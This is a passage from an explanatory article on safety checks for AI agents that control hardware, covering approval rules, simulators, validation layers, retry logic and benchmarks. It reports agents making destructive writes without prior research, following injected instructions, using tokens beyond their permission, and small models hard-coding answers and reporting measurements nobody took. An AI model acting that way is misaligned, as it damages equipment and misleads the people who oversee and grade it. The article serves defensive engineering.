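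Claude then tried to restore the old values, and the printer dropped off again. It disconnected a third time while, according to Claude, only read commands were running, and the cause is unclear. After fourteen web searches, Claude concluded that nobody could reset the counter over the network. Those searches would have been far more useful before the first write. As with the antenna angle on Mars Global Surveyor, the agent had damaged the settings it needed to reach the device and repair its mistake, although in this case somebody could walk to the printer.

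Christian's e-reader may be closer to permanent failure. Its boot loader is corrupted. Of the two available replacements, one can communicate with a computer but can't read the device's storage, and the other can read the storage but offers no way to repair it over USB. Christian had not solved this when he wrote. He does not explain how the boot loader became corrupted, so the case shows how hard recovery can be but can't be counted as damage by an agent.

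Well-documented cases of a coding agent permanently destroying hardware are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that it rarely happens. An ESP32 board costs a few dollars, and a hobbyist who ruins one will probably throw it away without writing about it. Companies have little reason to publish such accidents, and no agency collects reports of them as the NRC did for nuclear plants. The cases that become public tend to be dramatic or funny. They can show how an agent goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

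### Approval in two phases

Some developers now write rules for these operations. The rule file *Hardware Safety*, from aiwg, covers firmware, boot settings, disk encryption, partition tables and commands that write directly to a disk. A free software tool copies the file into the folders where coding agents read their instructions.

In the first phase, the agent records the current state of the system, works out what depends on it and presents a plan with no runnable commands. It also has to document how to undo the change, or state that it can't be undone without physical access. In the second phase, a person approves the change. Each destructive operation needs its own approval, even if the person has already approved others of the same kind.

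The first phase would have helped the printer's owner, because the agent could not have said what the settings controlled. It would also save a readout of the old state before a change. But a plan can go out of date while it waits for approval. If the agent records that board A is on `ttyACM0` and the boards restart before the person answers, the agent can flash the wrong board even though the person approved the right plan. The plan should therefore identify the board by its MAC address, and the flashing tool should read that address again after the approval.

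The file is worded as a hard stop and requires that violations be blocked, but it is only text for the model to read, like the rules PocketOS had. To enforce it, engineers need a program that intercepts the agent's commands before they run. Blocking commands by name will not be enough, because the same operation can often be done in several ways. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion with `curl`, a general program for web requests that developers use constantly. Removing the agent's permission to write to disks and giving it one approved flashing tool blocks more of these alternatives.

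### Testing firmware on simulated boards

Agents make fewer risky writes if they can find their mistakes before they touch a board. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for this purpose and presented it in November in *EMBEDGYM*. It runs the same file an engineer would flash onto a real board. It also simulates 41 parts, including sensors and displays, as well as the circuits between them and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections. The agent can set a sensor's value, press a button, and read the state of a pin or screen at a chosen time.

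Eight models each attempted 598 programming tasks for four types of chip under three conditions, for a total of 14,352 runs. Hidden tests then checked how the simulated hardware behaved.

| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile the firmware and read error messages | 79.9% |
| Also run it and read its text output | 80.8% |
| Also change inputs and inspect the parts | 89.1% |

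In the first condition, 99.7% of the firmware compiled, so compiling was poor evidence that it worked. Text output alone helped little, since agents used it to fix 7.1% of the tasks but it also led them to break 6.1% that had passed before. For example, the firmware in one task had to switch a light sensor between ordinary and ultraviolet light, but a wrong setting kept it in ordinary mode. The ultraviolet reading was always zero, as it would be for a working sensor indoors. The agent discovered the fault only when it simulated ultraviolet light and the reading stayed at zero.

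The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks in the third condition. Weaker models had more trouble with demanding software frameworks, though Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's pass rate on one of them rose from 27% to 58%. Agents did not always use what their simulations revealed. Of the 501 remaining failures that the researchers analysed, 43.1% involved a bug already visible in the agent's own simulator output. In another 34.9%, the agent had tried only normal inputs.

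Zhao and colleagues tested the simulator by flashing 60 of the agents' firmware files onto physical boards. Half of the files had passed in simulation and half had failed. The results matched in 59 cases. In the exception, firmware that had failed in simulation appeared to work on the board, because the board had a copy of a compass chip that was more tolerant than the original. All 30 files that had passed in simulation also worked on the boards. If one in ten such files failed on real boards, a sample of 30 would contain no failures only about 4% of the time, so the true failure rate is probably below one in ten. Firmware that passes in simulation could still fail on a board if a part is stricter than its data sheet.

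An important safety benefit of simulation is that it reduces the number of writes to physical hardware. Agents with full access ran an average of 3.9 simulations per task. On a physical board, each run would have required another flash and risked writing to the wrong port. An agent that works in the simulator can flash the real board once at the end.

EmbedGym does not test that last step. The simulator receives the agent's file directly, so the agent never has to choose between boards. It also resets all the parts before each run, and the tests check for crashes and wrong outputs, not for a burnt-out motor. Other researchers have let agents work on a real radio test bench, where no such reset exists. Zhao and colleagues point out that physical boards could replace the simulator while the agent keeps using the same commands. Whoever builds that version will have to add a check of the board's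 identity, because an agent trained in EmbedGym has never needed one.

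## A checking layer between model and device: the Device Context Protocol experiment

Esptool compares a firmware file with the connected chip before writing the file. A *validation layer*, software between the model and the device, similarly checks an agent's tool calls and rejects any that break declared rules on type, range or permission. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, May 2026) presented such a layer for small devices like lamps and door locks, and tested it on calls from five models. The protocol (DCP) refused every command the caller lacked permission to give. But a permitted command with a plausible value passes, even if the value is wrong or the command goes to the wrong device.

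### Rules in a manifest

DCP has two programs. The *Bridge* runs on an ordinary computer, offers the device's commands to the model as MCP tools and checks every call. The device's firmware carries out what the Bridge sends. The rules come from a *manifest*, a text file in which the device's developer describes each command. A DCP developer guide uses a lamp command named `blink` as its example.

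| Manifest entry for `blink` | What it does |
|---|---|
| `times`: a whole number from 1 to 20, normally 3 | The Bridge refuses other values and fills in 3 if the model gives none |
| `period`: a duration from 50 to 2,000 milliseconds, normally 200 | The same, and the model sees the unit in the tool's description |
| `capability: lamp.write` | The Bridge refuses callers without this permission |
| `idempotent: false` | The model gets a hint that repeating the call is unsafe |
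| `dry_run: true` | The model can ask for a preview instead of the action |

Suppose a user asks for five quick flashes, and the model calls `blink` with `times: 5` and `period: 100`.

1. The Bridge checks that the caller has a valid permission for `lamp.write`.
2. It finds `blink` in the manifest and compares both values with their types and ranges.
3. It packs the call into a short message with a version, a message type, a sequence number, a command number and the two values.
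4. The firmware looks up the command number and runs the matching function, which in the guide's example checks the ranges again.
5. The lamp flashes five times and the firmware replies "ok".

If the model's call specifies 9,999 flashes, it fails at step 2. The Bridge returns the status `range` and sends nothing to the lamp. The agent may then try 20, which the Bridge accepts, so a refusal does not necessarily involve a person.

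The checks add almost no delay. Yang measured a round trip of 15.60 milliseconds with DCP, compared with 15.59 for unchecked text messages on the same board. At that speed, 2,000 commands take about half a minute.

### Permissions that expire

The caller proves its permission with a token that lists the caller's allowed actions and the token's expiry time. The Bridge signs the token with a secret key, so the signature becomes invalid if a model adds a permission or extends the expiry time. For a door lock, DCP's examples recommend letting the agent only read the lock's state by default. An operator issues a separate token for unlocking, valid for 300 seconds, for example.

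During those 300 seconds, the agent can unlock the door any number of times. Yang acknowledges that the tokens are coarse, since they are not tied to particular commands, values or rates. Zscaler's token for deletions is stricter because it works only once, for one item.

DCP's tokens do not name a device. The project's specification, *Device Context Protocol*, lists their contents as only permissions, an expiry time and a session name. If the Bridges for two locks share a secret key, a token for one lock also opens the other. Giving each Bridge its own key would prevent this.

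The key must also be kept where the agent can't access it. The project's package page, DCP (2026), shows an operator storing the key in an environment variable, which programs in the same session can read, and issuing tokens with a one-line command. A coding agent with a terminal in that session could issue itself a token, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file.

### What a dry run returns

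A *dry run* sends the command with a different message type, so the device predicts the result without acting. In DCP's example for a stepper motor, which turns in small fixed steps, the device returns its current position and its predicted position after the move. The lamp's preview only repeats the requested number of flashes and their timing.

The motor's preview is more useful than the lamp's because it includes the motor's current position. If an agent expects the motor to be at position 1234 and the preview starts from 80, the agent may be addressing the wrong motor. The lamp's preview would look the same from any lamp, so an agent couldn't use it to detect this mistake.

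The specification forbids side effects during a dry run, but the device's developer has to implement this. In the guide's `blink` function, a single `if` statement returns the preview before the code that switches the lamp can run. If a developer declares `dry_run: true` but forgets that statement, the preview operates the equipment. Each dry run is therefore worth testing with the motor or heater disconnected.

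DCP encourages a dry run before irreversible actions but does not require one. An engineer could write a Bridge that unlocks a door only if a matching dry run came just before. But one program could send both the dry run and the unlock command, as with the two messages that operate a breaker.

### Five models and a lamp

Yang gave the models a lamp with three tools, which set the brightness, changed a text label and rebooted the lamp. The experiment used 60 adversarial prompts, ten in each of six categories: out-of-range values, confused units, wrong data types, unknown commands, commands without permission, and prompt injection. In *prompt injection*, text that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. Yang took the templates for that category from AgentDojo, an established test of attacks on agents.

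Each model received each prompt three times. The 900 attempts produced 675 usable tool calls, and Yang left out prompts that a model declined or answered in words. He then ran the same recorded calls through the DCP Bridge and three other checkers.

| Kind of prompt | Calls that DCP refused | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot without permission | 138 of 138 (100%) | The callers had no permission to reboot |
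| Prompt injection | 125 of 160 (78%) | 118 labels broke the text rules, and 7 calls tried to reboot |
| Value out of range | 11% | The models had already corrected most values |
| Confused units | 6% | The models had already corrected most values |

Plain MCP let all 138 reboot calls through and stopped only 2 of the 160 injection calls.

The 100% figure is unsurprising, because the Bridge compares a required permission with a list, and none of these callers had it. Any correct program would reject all 138 calls. The result also shows that models readily ask for actions they are not allowed to take, so the check is needed. An operator who never wants an agent to reboot the lamp could also leave out the reboot tool. Permissions are more useful for commands that an agent needs occasionally.

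The 78% figure mostly concerns labels. In 153 of the 160 calls, the model put the attack text into the lamp's label, where it may look odd but does not operate anything. The other seven calls followed the attacker's instruction to reboot, and DCP stopped all of them. The figure is therefore not the share of harmful physical actions prevented.

Yang also added DCP's text rules during the experiment. Release notes for DCP's *v0.3.1* (2026) describe a first run of 295 calls from two models, in which every label passed because manifests could not restrict text. Yang then added a maximum length and a permitted pattern and reran the same calls, and refusals rose from 30% to 50%. The 78% figure comes from the later set of five models, although the caption of the paper's chart still gives 50%. Because the experiment shaped the rules, it is weaker evidence of how they handle new attacks.

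### Why so few bad numbers reached the Bridge

A range check refuses every value outside the range, so the 11% reflects the models' behavior more than the check's effectiveness. When asked to set the brightness to 200, the models overwhelmingly sent 100, the maximum. When asked for "half", they sent 50. The Bridge did not refuse these values because they were within the range.

These corrections are harmless for a lamp, but on other equipment an impossible value can be a sign that the operator made a mistake. An operator who asks for 200 on a pump that goes up to 100 may have meant 20, or may have been thinking of a different pump. A refusal would reveal the mistake. If the model instead sends 100 without telling the operator, the mistake stays hidden and the pump runs at full speed. Agents that control equipment should therefore pass on the requested value or ask about it, and let the Bridge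 do the refusing. Yang does not report how many of the accepted values were the ones the user wanted.

Yang tested his own protocol. Developers have since replaced all five models he used: DeepSeek V3, two versions of Qwen, GLM-4 and MiniMax M2.5. He left testing of leading closed models, such as Claude and GPT, for later work. Newer models may follow fewer injected instructions or correct more numbers, which would change the percentages, but the Bridge would still return the same result for any given call.

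### An ordinary schema did equally well

One of the other checkers used OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services. Yang wrote a description with limits, text patterns and permissions, and it matched DCP in every category. So the benefit comes from declaring and enforcing the rules, and DCP is only one way to do that. MCP tools describe their parameters in much the same schema language, so a developer could add a length limit and a pattern to a plain MCP tool and catch the same 118 labels.

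Yang replies that OpenAPI software is far too large for the small chips that DCP can run on. This is a fair argument for DCP's compact messages, but not for its safety checks, which run on the Bridge's computer. That computer could check a call against an OpenAPI schema and then send a short message to the chip.

The gap DCP is meant to fill may also be smaller than Yang suggests. He argues that MCP does not reach microcontrollers, yet Espressif provides an MCP server that runs directly on several ESP32 chips, the chip family he tested DCP on. His argument is stronger for chips with only 32 to 64 kilobytes of program storage. DCP needs 27.6 kilobytes, which would fill 43% to 86% of that space.

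### A furnace set to 900

Suppose a work order says to heat aluminium parts to 900 °F, which is 482 °C. The furnace's manifest has a command `set_temperature` that accepts 0 to 1,200 °C. The agent copies the number from the order and sends 900. (The furnace and its manifest are invented.)

| Check | Result for `set_temperature: 900` |
|---|---|
| Does the command exist? | Yes |
| Does the caller have permission? | Yes |
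| Is the value a number? | Yes |
| Is it between 0 and 1,200? | Yes |
| Is it in degrees Celsius? | The Bridge cannot check, because the call contains only the number |

The furnace heats to 900 °C. Aluminium melts at about 660 °C, so the parts are lost, and no later command can restore them.

The Bridge shows the word "celsius" to the model beside the field and relies on the model to convert. This probably prevents many mistakes by prompting the model to convert a value such as 900 °F, but Yang's claim that declaring units eliminates a whole class of unit errors is too strong. The specification also treats the unit as a free-form label and makes it optional for most parameters.

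The range catches an unconverted Fahrenheit number only if it exceeds 1,200, so orders for temperatures up to 1,200 °F (649 °C) can go through unconverted. A tighter range catches more of these errors. If an engineer limits this job to 500 °C, the Bridge refuses 900, but it still accepts 450 from an order that meant 450 °F (232 °C).

Sending the unit with the value is a better solution. The agent would have to write "900, fahrenheit", and the Bridge would convert it to 482 °C before checking the range. A model could still attach the wrong unit, so the Bridge should compare the value and unit with the original order if it has access to one. A dry run that returns "would heat from 20 °C to 900 °C" would also give a reviewer a chance to notice the error.

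### The right command for a different device

A DCP message contains no device address. An operator chooses the device when starting the Bridge, by giving a serial port, a Bluetooth address or a topic name on a message network. The manifest gives the device an identifier, such as `lamp-kitchen-01`, but the Bridge does not send it.

This recreates the problem of the two boards that swapped ports. If heaters A and B swap ports after a restart, a Bridge that reconnects to the old port checks calls against heater A's manifest but sends them to heater B. The calls pass the permission, type and range checks because they are valid for A, and B runs them and replies "ok" because it has the same commands.

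DCP's optional message signatures could prevent this. If each heater had its own secret key, B would reject a message signed for A. The specification recommends signatures for shared cables and public message servers, so an engineer might not think to use them for two heaters on separate USB cables. Checking the chip's MAC address before each write would also work here.

Checks in the firmware help if the two devices have different limits. If heater A allows 200 °C and heater B only 60 °C, a message setting 150 °C passes the Bridge, but B's own range check can reject it. Under DCP, the developer decides whether the Bridge, the device or both enforce the range.

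### Two names with the same number

To keep messages short, DCP replaces each command's name with a 16-bit checksum of the name, which is a number from 0 to 65,535. The Bridge and the firmware can each calculate this number, so they don't need to exchange a list. Two different names can produce the same number.

If the numbers were random, each pair of command names would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of clashing. A device with 50 commands has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so its chance of at least one clash would be about 1.9%. A lamp with three commands has only three pairs, so its chance would be about 0.005%. Among 1,000 different products with 50 commands each, about 18 or 19 would contain a clash.

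Real names are not random. The checksum treats a name as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of division, and keeps the remainder. Two names of equal length clash when the difference between them is a multiple of the divisor, as with `heat_pad` and `heat_act`, or `set_rot` and `set_cmd`. Names of equal length that differ only within two neighbouring characters, such as `valve_12` and `valve_13`, never clash.

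Neither the paper nor the specification describes a check for clashes. The effect of a clash depends on how the firmware looks up the number. The developer guide shows a table of numbers and functions. If the firmware searches such a table from the top, it runs the first function whose number matches. DCP's collection of examples instead describes the look-up as a `switch` statement. A C++ compiler rejects a `switch` with two identical cases, so the developer would discover the clash before flashing the device.

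An undetected clash could bypass the Bridge's checks, because the Bridge would apply the range and permission for `heat_pad` while the device ran `heat_act`. In the guide's example, a function skips parameters it does not recognise and uses its default values, so the wrong function might run with settings that nobody sent. Developers can prevent this with a few lines of code that calculate every number when the Bridge loads the manifest and stop if two match.

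### A "busy" reply after a successful command

A valid call can also produce a false error. The Bridge waits two seconds for a reply by default, then returns `busy`. According to the specification, `busy` means the device cannot handle the call right now. But twenty flashes of 200 milliseconds take four seconds, and the guide's function replies only after the last one, so the agent gets `busy` while the lamp is flashing as requested.

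An agent that retries would make the lamp flash 40 times. The guide advises developers to shorten slow actions, or to acknowledge the command at once and report completion later. The entry `idempotent: false` might keep a model from retrying, but the Bridge does not enforce it.

Duplicates can also arise on the way to the device. For MQTT, a messaging protocol common in home automation, the specification recommends a delivery setting that guarantees each message arrives at least once, so it may arrive twice. A device could use each message's sequence number to discard repeats, but the specification requires only that the device return the number in its reply.

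### IoT-MCP reads sensors without these checks

*IoT-MCP* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) had already connected models to small devices. Its lead author is not the Yang who designed DCP. The system supports 22 types of sensor and six families of microcontroller, with a separate MCP server for each sensor function. In tests with Claude 3.5 Haiku, all 114 basic tasks succeeded in each of ten runs. Responses averaged 205 milliseconds, and the software on the chip needed up to 74 kilobytes of memory.

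The paper describes no range or permission checks. Their absence matters more for setting a heater than for reading a thermometer, since a wrong reading causes no harm until somebody acts on it. Experience with sensors does not carry over to equipment that moves. For example, IoT-MCP stores requests in an intermediate server so that a brief disconnection does not stall the model. A temperature reading delayed this way is usually harmless, but a delayed command to close a valve could arrive after someone has started the pump.

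Unlike DCP's messages, each IoT-MCP reply includes the sensor's name and a unique identifier, so the receiving program can detect an answer from the wrong type of sensor. The program could tell two identical thermometers apart only if they had separate names.

An Internet-Draft posted with the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, proposes a similar security-checked layer through which agents can operate hardware and people can audit what the agents did. Anyone can post such a draft, and this one is not an adopted standard.

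### Asking whether an action can be undone

DCP checks whether a call is allowed, but not whether its effects can be reversed. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to determine this before each call. For every tool that changes something, a person records which other tool could reverse the change, under what conditions, and what would be lost. The program then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action.

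Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. Fully reversible steps score near 1, steps with a partial remedy score less, and irreversible steps score 0. The sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no sequence exists.

The researchers tested the method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six models. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program often blocked returns and exchanges in those tasks, though many of them may have been legitimate requests.

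One version of the method had almost no ways to undo an airline action, so it blocked nearly every change. It gained about as much as the full method (0.087 against 0.080 points). The airline gains may therefore come from blocking more calls rather than from judging reversibility well. Kang and colleagues also caution that task scores do not measure prevented harm.

For equipment, the most promising feature is that a rule can depend on the current state. An engineer could declare that closing valve 12 is reversible only while the pump is off, which MCP's fixed labels cannot express. But a list that only pairs "close" with "open" would give the action a high score even while the seal overheats. The furnace has the same problem, because a command to cool down reverses the temperature setting but does not undo the melting of the aluminium.

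## Tests of agents on instruments, robots and home devices

An agent controlling a lamp can make few kinds of mistakes, and customer service involves no physical tasks. Other researchers have tested agents on longer physical tasks, such as running a biology experiment, assembling LEGO or setting up a radio link. Most of these tests ran in simulation, so they show how agents fail but not what the failures would have damaged.

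### Eleven kinds of task without real equipment

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presented W2W-Bench, a benchmark with 11 families of tasks in which an agent has to observe something, act and check the result. The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. They ran each combination on 10 to 30 cases.

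According to the appendix, nine of the eleven families run in simulators, including home control, the biology laboratory and LEGO assembly. In the other two, agents work from recorded material, searching long documents and interpreting hospital patients' vital signs. The abstract, however, describes real robotic arms, cameras and sensors.

| Task family | Lowest score | Highest score | What the score measures |
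|---|---|---|---|
| Home control | 45 | 99 | Weighted share of conditions met |
| Biology laboratory | 59 | 85 | Weighted sum of six marks |
| LEGO assembly | 0 | 50 | Share of structures correct in every respect |

In home control, every configuration scored about 89 or more with three of the five harnesses, but scores were much lower with the other two. Claude Opus 5 scored 94 with Claude Code but 45 with Factory Droid, so it is hard to predict how well a model will control a house without knowing the harness. In the biology laboratory, the configurations that used Codex CLI or Claude Code scored between 71 and 76.

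The LEGO and biology scores in the table measure different things, so they do not show that agents are better at biology. A LEGO structure counts only if every brick is within 3 millimetres and 10 degrees of its place, all the studs connect as planned and the structure stands by itself. The biology score gives partial credit, and only 30% of it depends on getting the right liquids into the right wells, so an agent that failed entirely at that but earned full marks for everything else would score 70.

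Small differences in score also mean little with so few cases. An agent that builds half of all structures correctly in the long run would score 35% or less, or 65% or more, in about a quarter of 20-case tests.

### Changes the models imagined and errors they missed

Dai and colleagues describe several failures in which a model's picture of the scene no longer matched reality. One is a *hallucinated state change*, in which the model treats a change as real although it did not happen. In one LEGO case, the supporting bricks had slid 66 to 73 millimetres out of place, but Opus 5 reported that it had repaired the damage and planned to put the next brick where the support used to be.

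Small misalignments are harder to see. Bricks that looked assembled sometimes only overlapped, and the models missed gaps of a few millimetres even with pictures from several angles. They also failed to correct for some larger shifts. When a two-brick structure drifted by about 21 millimetres, more than the width of two studs, GPT-6 Astra treated this as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates.

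The agents did not always fix problems they noticed. Opus 5 picked up a base brick that had flipped over, put it back upside down and kept building on it. The published counts for ten cases add up to six for GPT-6 Astra and eleven for Opus 5, so these cases are more useful as examples than for calculating rates.

In home control, agents made a similar error with time instead of distance. Fifteen tasks had timing conditions, such as reaching a temperature by a deadline. Opus 5 met all the conditions in ten of them, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in eight each. Agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was in the wrong state when the time came. When a scheduler accepts a job, it confirms only that the job is on the list, much as a DNP3 device can confirm a command it has only queued.

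Cameras show many laboratory objects poorly. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory safety, gives transparent glassware as an example. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robot chemists, describes how a robot may drop a vial, or grip a rack with a misplaced vial, without detecting the error. A scale under the rack would often provide better evidence than another photograph.

### How one pipetting error spreads

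Many experiments need a series of dilutions, and each tube in the series gets its contents from the one before. Suppose an agent has a solution with 1,000 units of a drug per microlitre and four tubes with 90 microlitres of water each. It should move 10 microlitres of the solution into tube 1, then 10 from tube 1 into tube 2, and so on, which dilutes the drug tenfold each time. On the first transfer, an air bubble gets into the pipette and only 5 microlitres arrive. Every later transfer is perfect. (The figures are invented.)

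| Tube | Intended concentration | Actual concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0526 |

All four tubes contain about half of what their labels say. If the drug works in tube 2 but not in tube 3, the agent will record an effective dose of 10 when the true figure is about 5. Checking the later transfers won't reveal the mistake, because they were done correctly.

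If somebody notices the error before the second transfer, the agent can add the missing 5 microlitres to tube 1 and continue. After the fourth transfer, it has to make the whole series again, which takes more drug, clean pipette tips and time.

The laboratory in W2W-Bench includes faults of this kind, among them actions that only partly take effect. Before running a command, the harness checks volumes, the state of the tip, contamination, the order of steps and whether the agent has observed the laboratory recently enough. Engineers could use this last check on real equipment to block commands based on outdated information. After an unclear result, the agent is supposed to look again before it retries.

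### A 5 ml dose that becomes 10 ml

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the same remedy in August 2026: the agent checks the device before retrying a command. The check is meant to keep the agent from repeating a command after a false error.

Suppose a beaker contains 20 ml, and an agent tells a pump to add 5 ml. The pump delivers 0.5 ml per second, so the dose takes ten seconds, but the agent's software reports a timeout after two seconds without a reply. The agent sends the command again, and the pump delivers a second dose after finishing the first. The beaker ends up with 30 ml instead of 25, although both commands contained the correct volume and went to the correct pump.

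The verify-before-retry method puts a small program between the agent and the pump. For this dose, it works as follows:

1. It sends the command with a unique number.
2. If the pump reports success or a definite failure, it passes that on and stops.
3. If the reply is missing or unclear, it waits and then reads the scale.
4. If the scale shows 25 ml, it reports success.
5. If the reading is inconclusive, it waits and reads again.
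6. If the reading shows that the dose did not happen, it sends the command again with the same number.

A program that waits only three seconds before reading the scale gets 21.5 ml, treats the dose as incomplete and causes the same overdose. According to Li, the program must wait D + L before it reads the sensor, where D is the longest a command can take and L is the sensor's lag. With a limit of ten seconds for the pump and a lag of two seconds for the scale, the safe wait is 12 seconds.

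The check also has to compare the right quantity. Suppose the pump is meant to add 5 ml to 20 ml but jams after 3 ml, so the scale shows 23 ml. A program that checks only whether the pump ran will report success, and one that repeats the full dose will overshoot to 28 ml. The program should add the missing 2 ml or stop and call somebody.

### What the check achieved, and what it needs

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method on two simulated office tasks: recording an invoice, and activating a customer's account and sending one welcome message. They injected timeouts, delayed updates and partial writes at three levels of severity, with 25 runs per setting.

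| Fault level | Runs with a duplicate, customer task | Runs with a duplicate, invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% without the check, 0% with it | 32% without, 0% with |
| Medium | 44% without, 16% with | 52% without, 16% with |
| High | 72% without, 20% with | 76% without, 20% with |

Task success also improved, from 64% to 100% for the customer task at the highest level. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers instructed the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the unique number. All runs used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and Li's results show that stronger models often check without being told to.

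A separate run compared three versions of the agent on the customer task. Agents that always retried produced duplicates about 42% of the time, those that checked and then retried 28%, and those that checked but never retried 20%. The last group also completed the most tasks. The gap between the two checking versions is small, but never retrying is still a sensible default for a pump, because a person can add a missing 5 ml but can't remove an extra 5 ml.

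As printed, the algorithm returns "failure" after its last retry without reading the result. The study allowed one retry, so a second dose that worked would look like a failure, and the agent might order a third. Anyone who copies the method should add a check after the last retry and, if the result is still unclear, have the program return "unknown" and stop.

The researchers calculate the unique number from the agent's name, the action, its arguments and a block of time. If a recipe calls for two doses of 5 ml in quick succession, both may get the same number, and the pump will then skip the second as a repeat. Numbering the steps of the recipe avoids this.

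The method requires a state that the program can read or a pump that stores command numbers, and preferably both. A command number alone can prevent a second dose, but the agent still won't know whether the first one was delivered. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the difference by crashing an agent's software partway through its actions. The complete system repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu switched off the step that compares the agent's records with the target, the system still repeated no actions, but all 100 crashes after a completed action left the outcome unknown.

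If the pump doesn't store command numbers and nothing measures the liquid, no retry rule is safe. Engineers can sometimes make retries safe by changing the command. For example, repeating "Fill to 25 ml" does no harm if the pump's own controller reads the level.

A program should also control retries, because models are inconsistent in choosing whether to retry. Liu and colleagues gave models a list of possible actions after a timeout, and two of the models chose "retry" 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it was listed first.

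### A radio bench with limits in code

In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) let agents work on real equipment. Their bench had two software-controlled radios, one to transmit and one to receive, plus a commercial receiver and a *backscatter tag*, a low-power device that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal. The agents wrote the tag's firmware, flashed it and tried to get a link working.

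Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, attempted each of four tasks twice. The first time, they ran in their makers' ordinary coding agents with the hardware attached. The second time, they could reach the hardware only through the LoopHIL harness.

| Task | Completed without the harness | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a steady signal | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send and decode data packets | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
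| Send packets from the tag | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Send packets from the tag that the commercial receiver accepts | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Six attempts succeeded only with the harness, and none succeeded only without it. If the harness made no difference, all six would favour it only one time in 64, so the improvement is probably real even with one run per cell. The cause is less clear. Shah and colleagues credit hardware in the loop, but the agents had the hardware in both conditions. The harness added tested tools, readings from the instruments, expert notes and a series of checks that identify the faulty device. On the hardest task, its ready-made tools also meant the agents did not have to configure the commercial receiver themselves.

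Transmit power matters more for safety than the completion rate. Without the harness, agents transmitting the steady signal exceeded the requested power by up to about 19 decibels, or roughly 80 times the requested power. Nobody can call back a radio signal, and one that is too strong can disturb other people's equipment. With the harness, every run used the requested power, because the program calculates power, frequency and transmission time before a command reaches the radio and refuses commands over the limit.

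These limits resemble the range checks in DCP and share a weakness with them, which is that the program relies on the values the agent's firmware declares. If the firmware declares one frequency for the tag and produces another, the calculation can pass while the tag transmits outside the permitted band. A spectrum analyser can detect this, but only after the tag starts transmitting.

The harness also keeps the agent from sending commands to a port name it has made up. Each tool looks up its device's address in a configuration file that the agent cannot change, and the agent's own scripts cannot access USB or serial ports.

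### Checking what the agent reports

An agent on a test bench often produces the measurements used to judge whether it has succeeded. Shah and colleagues therefore decoded each signal with their own software and confirmed that the radio had really recorded it. On the hardest task, they also compared the agent's log with the receiver's output.

Seven runs without the harness reported results that met the thresholds but failed this check, all from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In some runs the model had written the expected answer into its code. In others it had reported a value that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software. The harness reduced such claims to four. A grader who trusted the reports would have counted all of them as successes, and a plant operator who trusted them might have started the equipment.

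The larger models made no such claims on the four basic tasks. But in an additional test, agents had to reduce the tag's power consumption once the link worked, and in three runs they reported power figures that nobody had measured.

In that test, the harness's check was also more tolerant than the equipment. Completion with the harness fell from five of six runs to one. The extra work took time, and each change to save power could shift the tag's timing slightly. The harness's decoder still accepted a signal with shifted timing, but the commercial receiver rejected it. In one run, the receiver stopped producing output after a change, and the agent restored the earlier version.

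### Robots in November 2026

Agents have recently done well at moving robots around. In a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages.

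Handling objects was much harder. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

The same month, Google DeepMind reported a much higher success rate of 96% for a humanoid robot that used its models to pick and pack car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The two figures don't show which system is better, because this robot did one kind of job with models built for robotics, while the simulated humanoid did ten different jobs under the control of a general language model.

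An average score across many tasks also depends on which tasks the designers chose. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly led a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. The model struggled with precise movements but did very well where general knowledge helped, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Another model might have won if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

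Better control software can raise a score without a better model, as it did on the radio bench. Laurente-Ticong reports a test by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. New controls let the model adjust the speed and send several commands in one response. Successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

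### What a success rate leaves out

A robot that fails in 4% of attempts might drop a bolt each time it fails, or it might damage a press. The expected loss per attempt is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its cost, added up over all kinds. The following figures, for 1,000 attempts each, are invented.

| Robot | Success rate | Failures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 40 dropped parts at $5 each | $200 |
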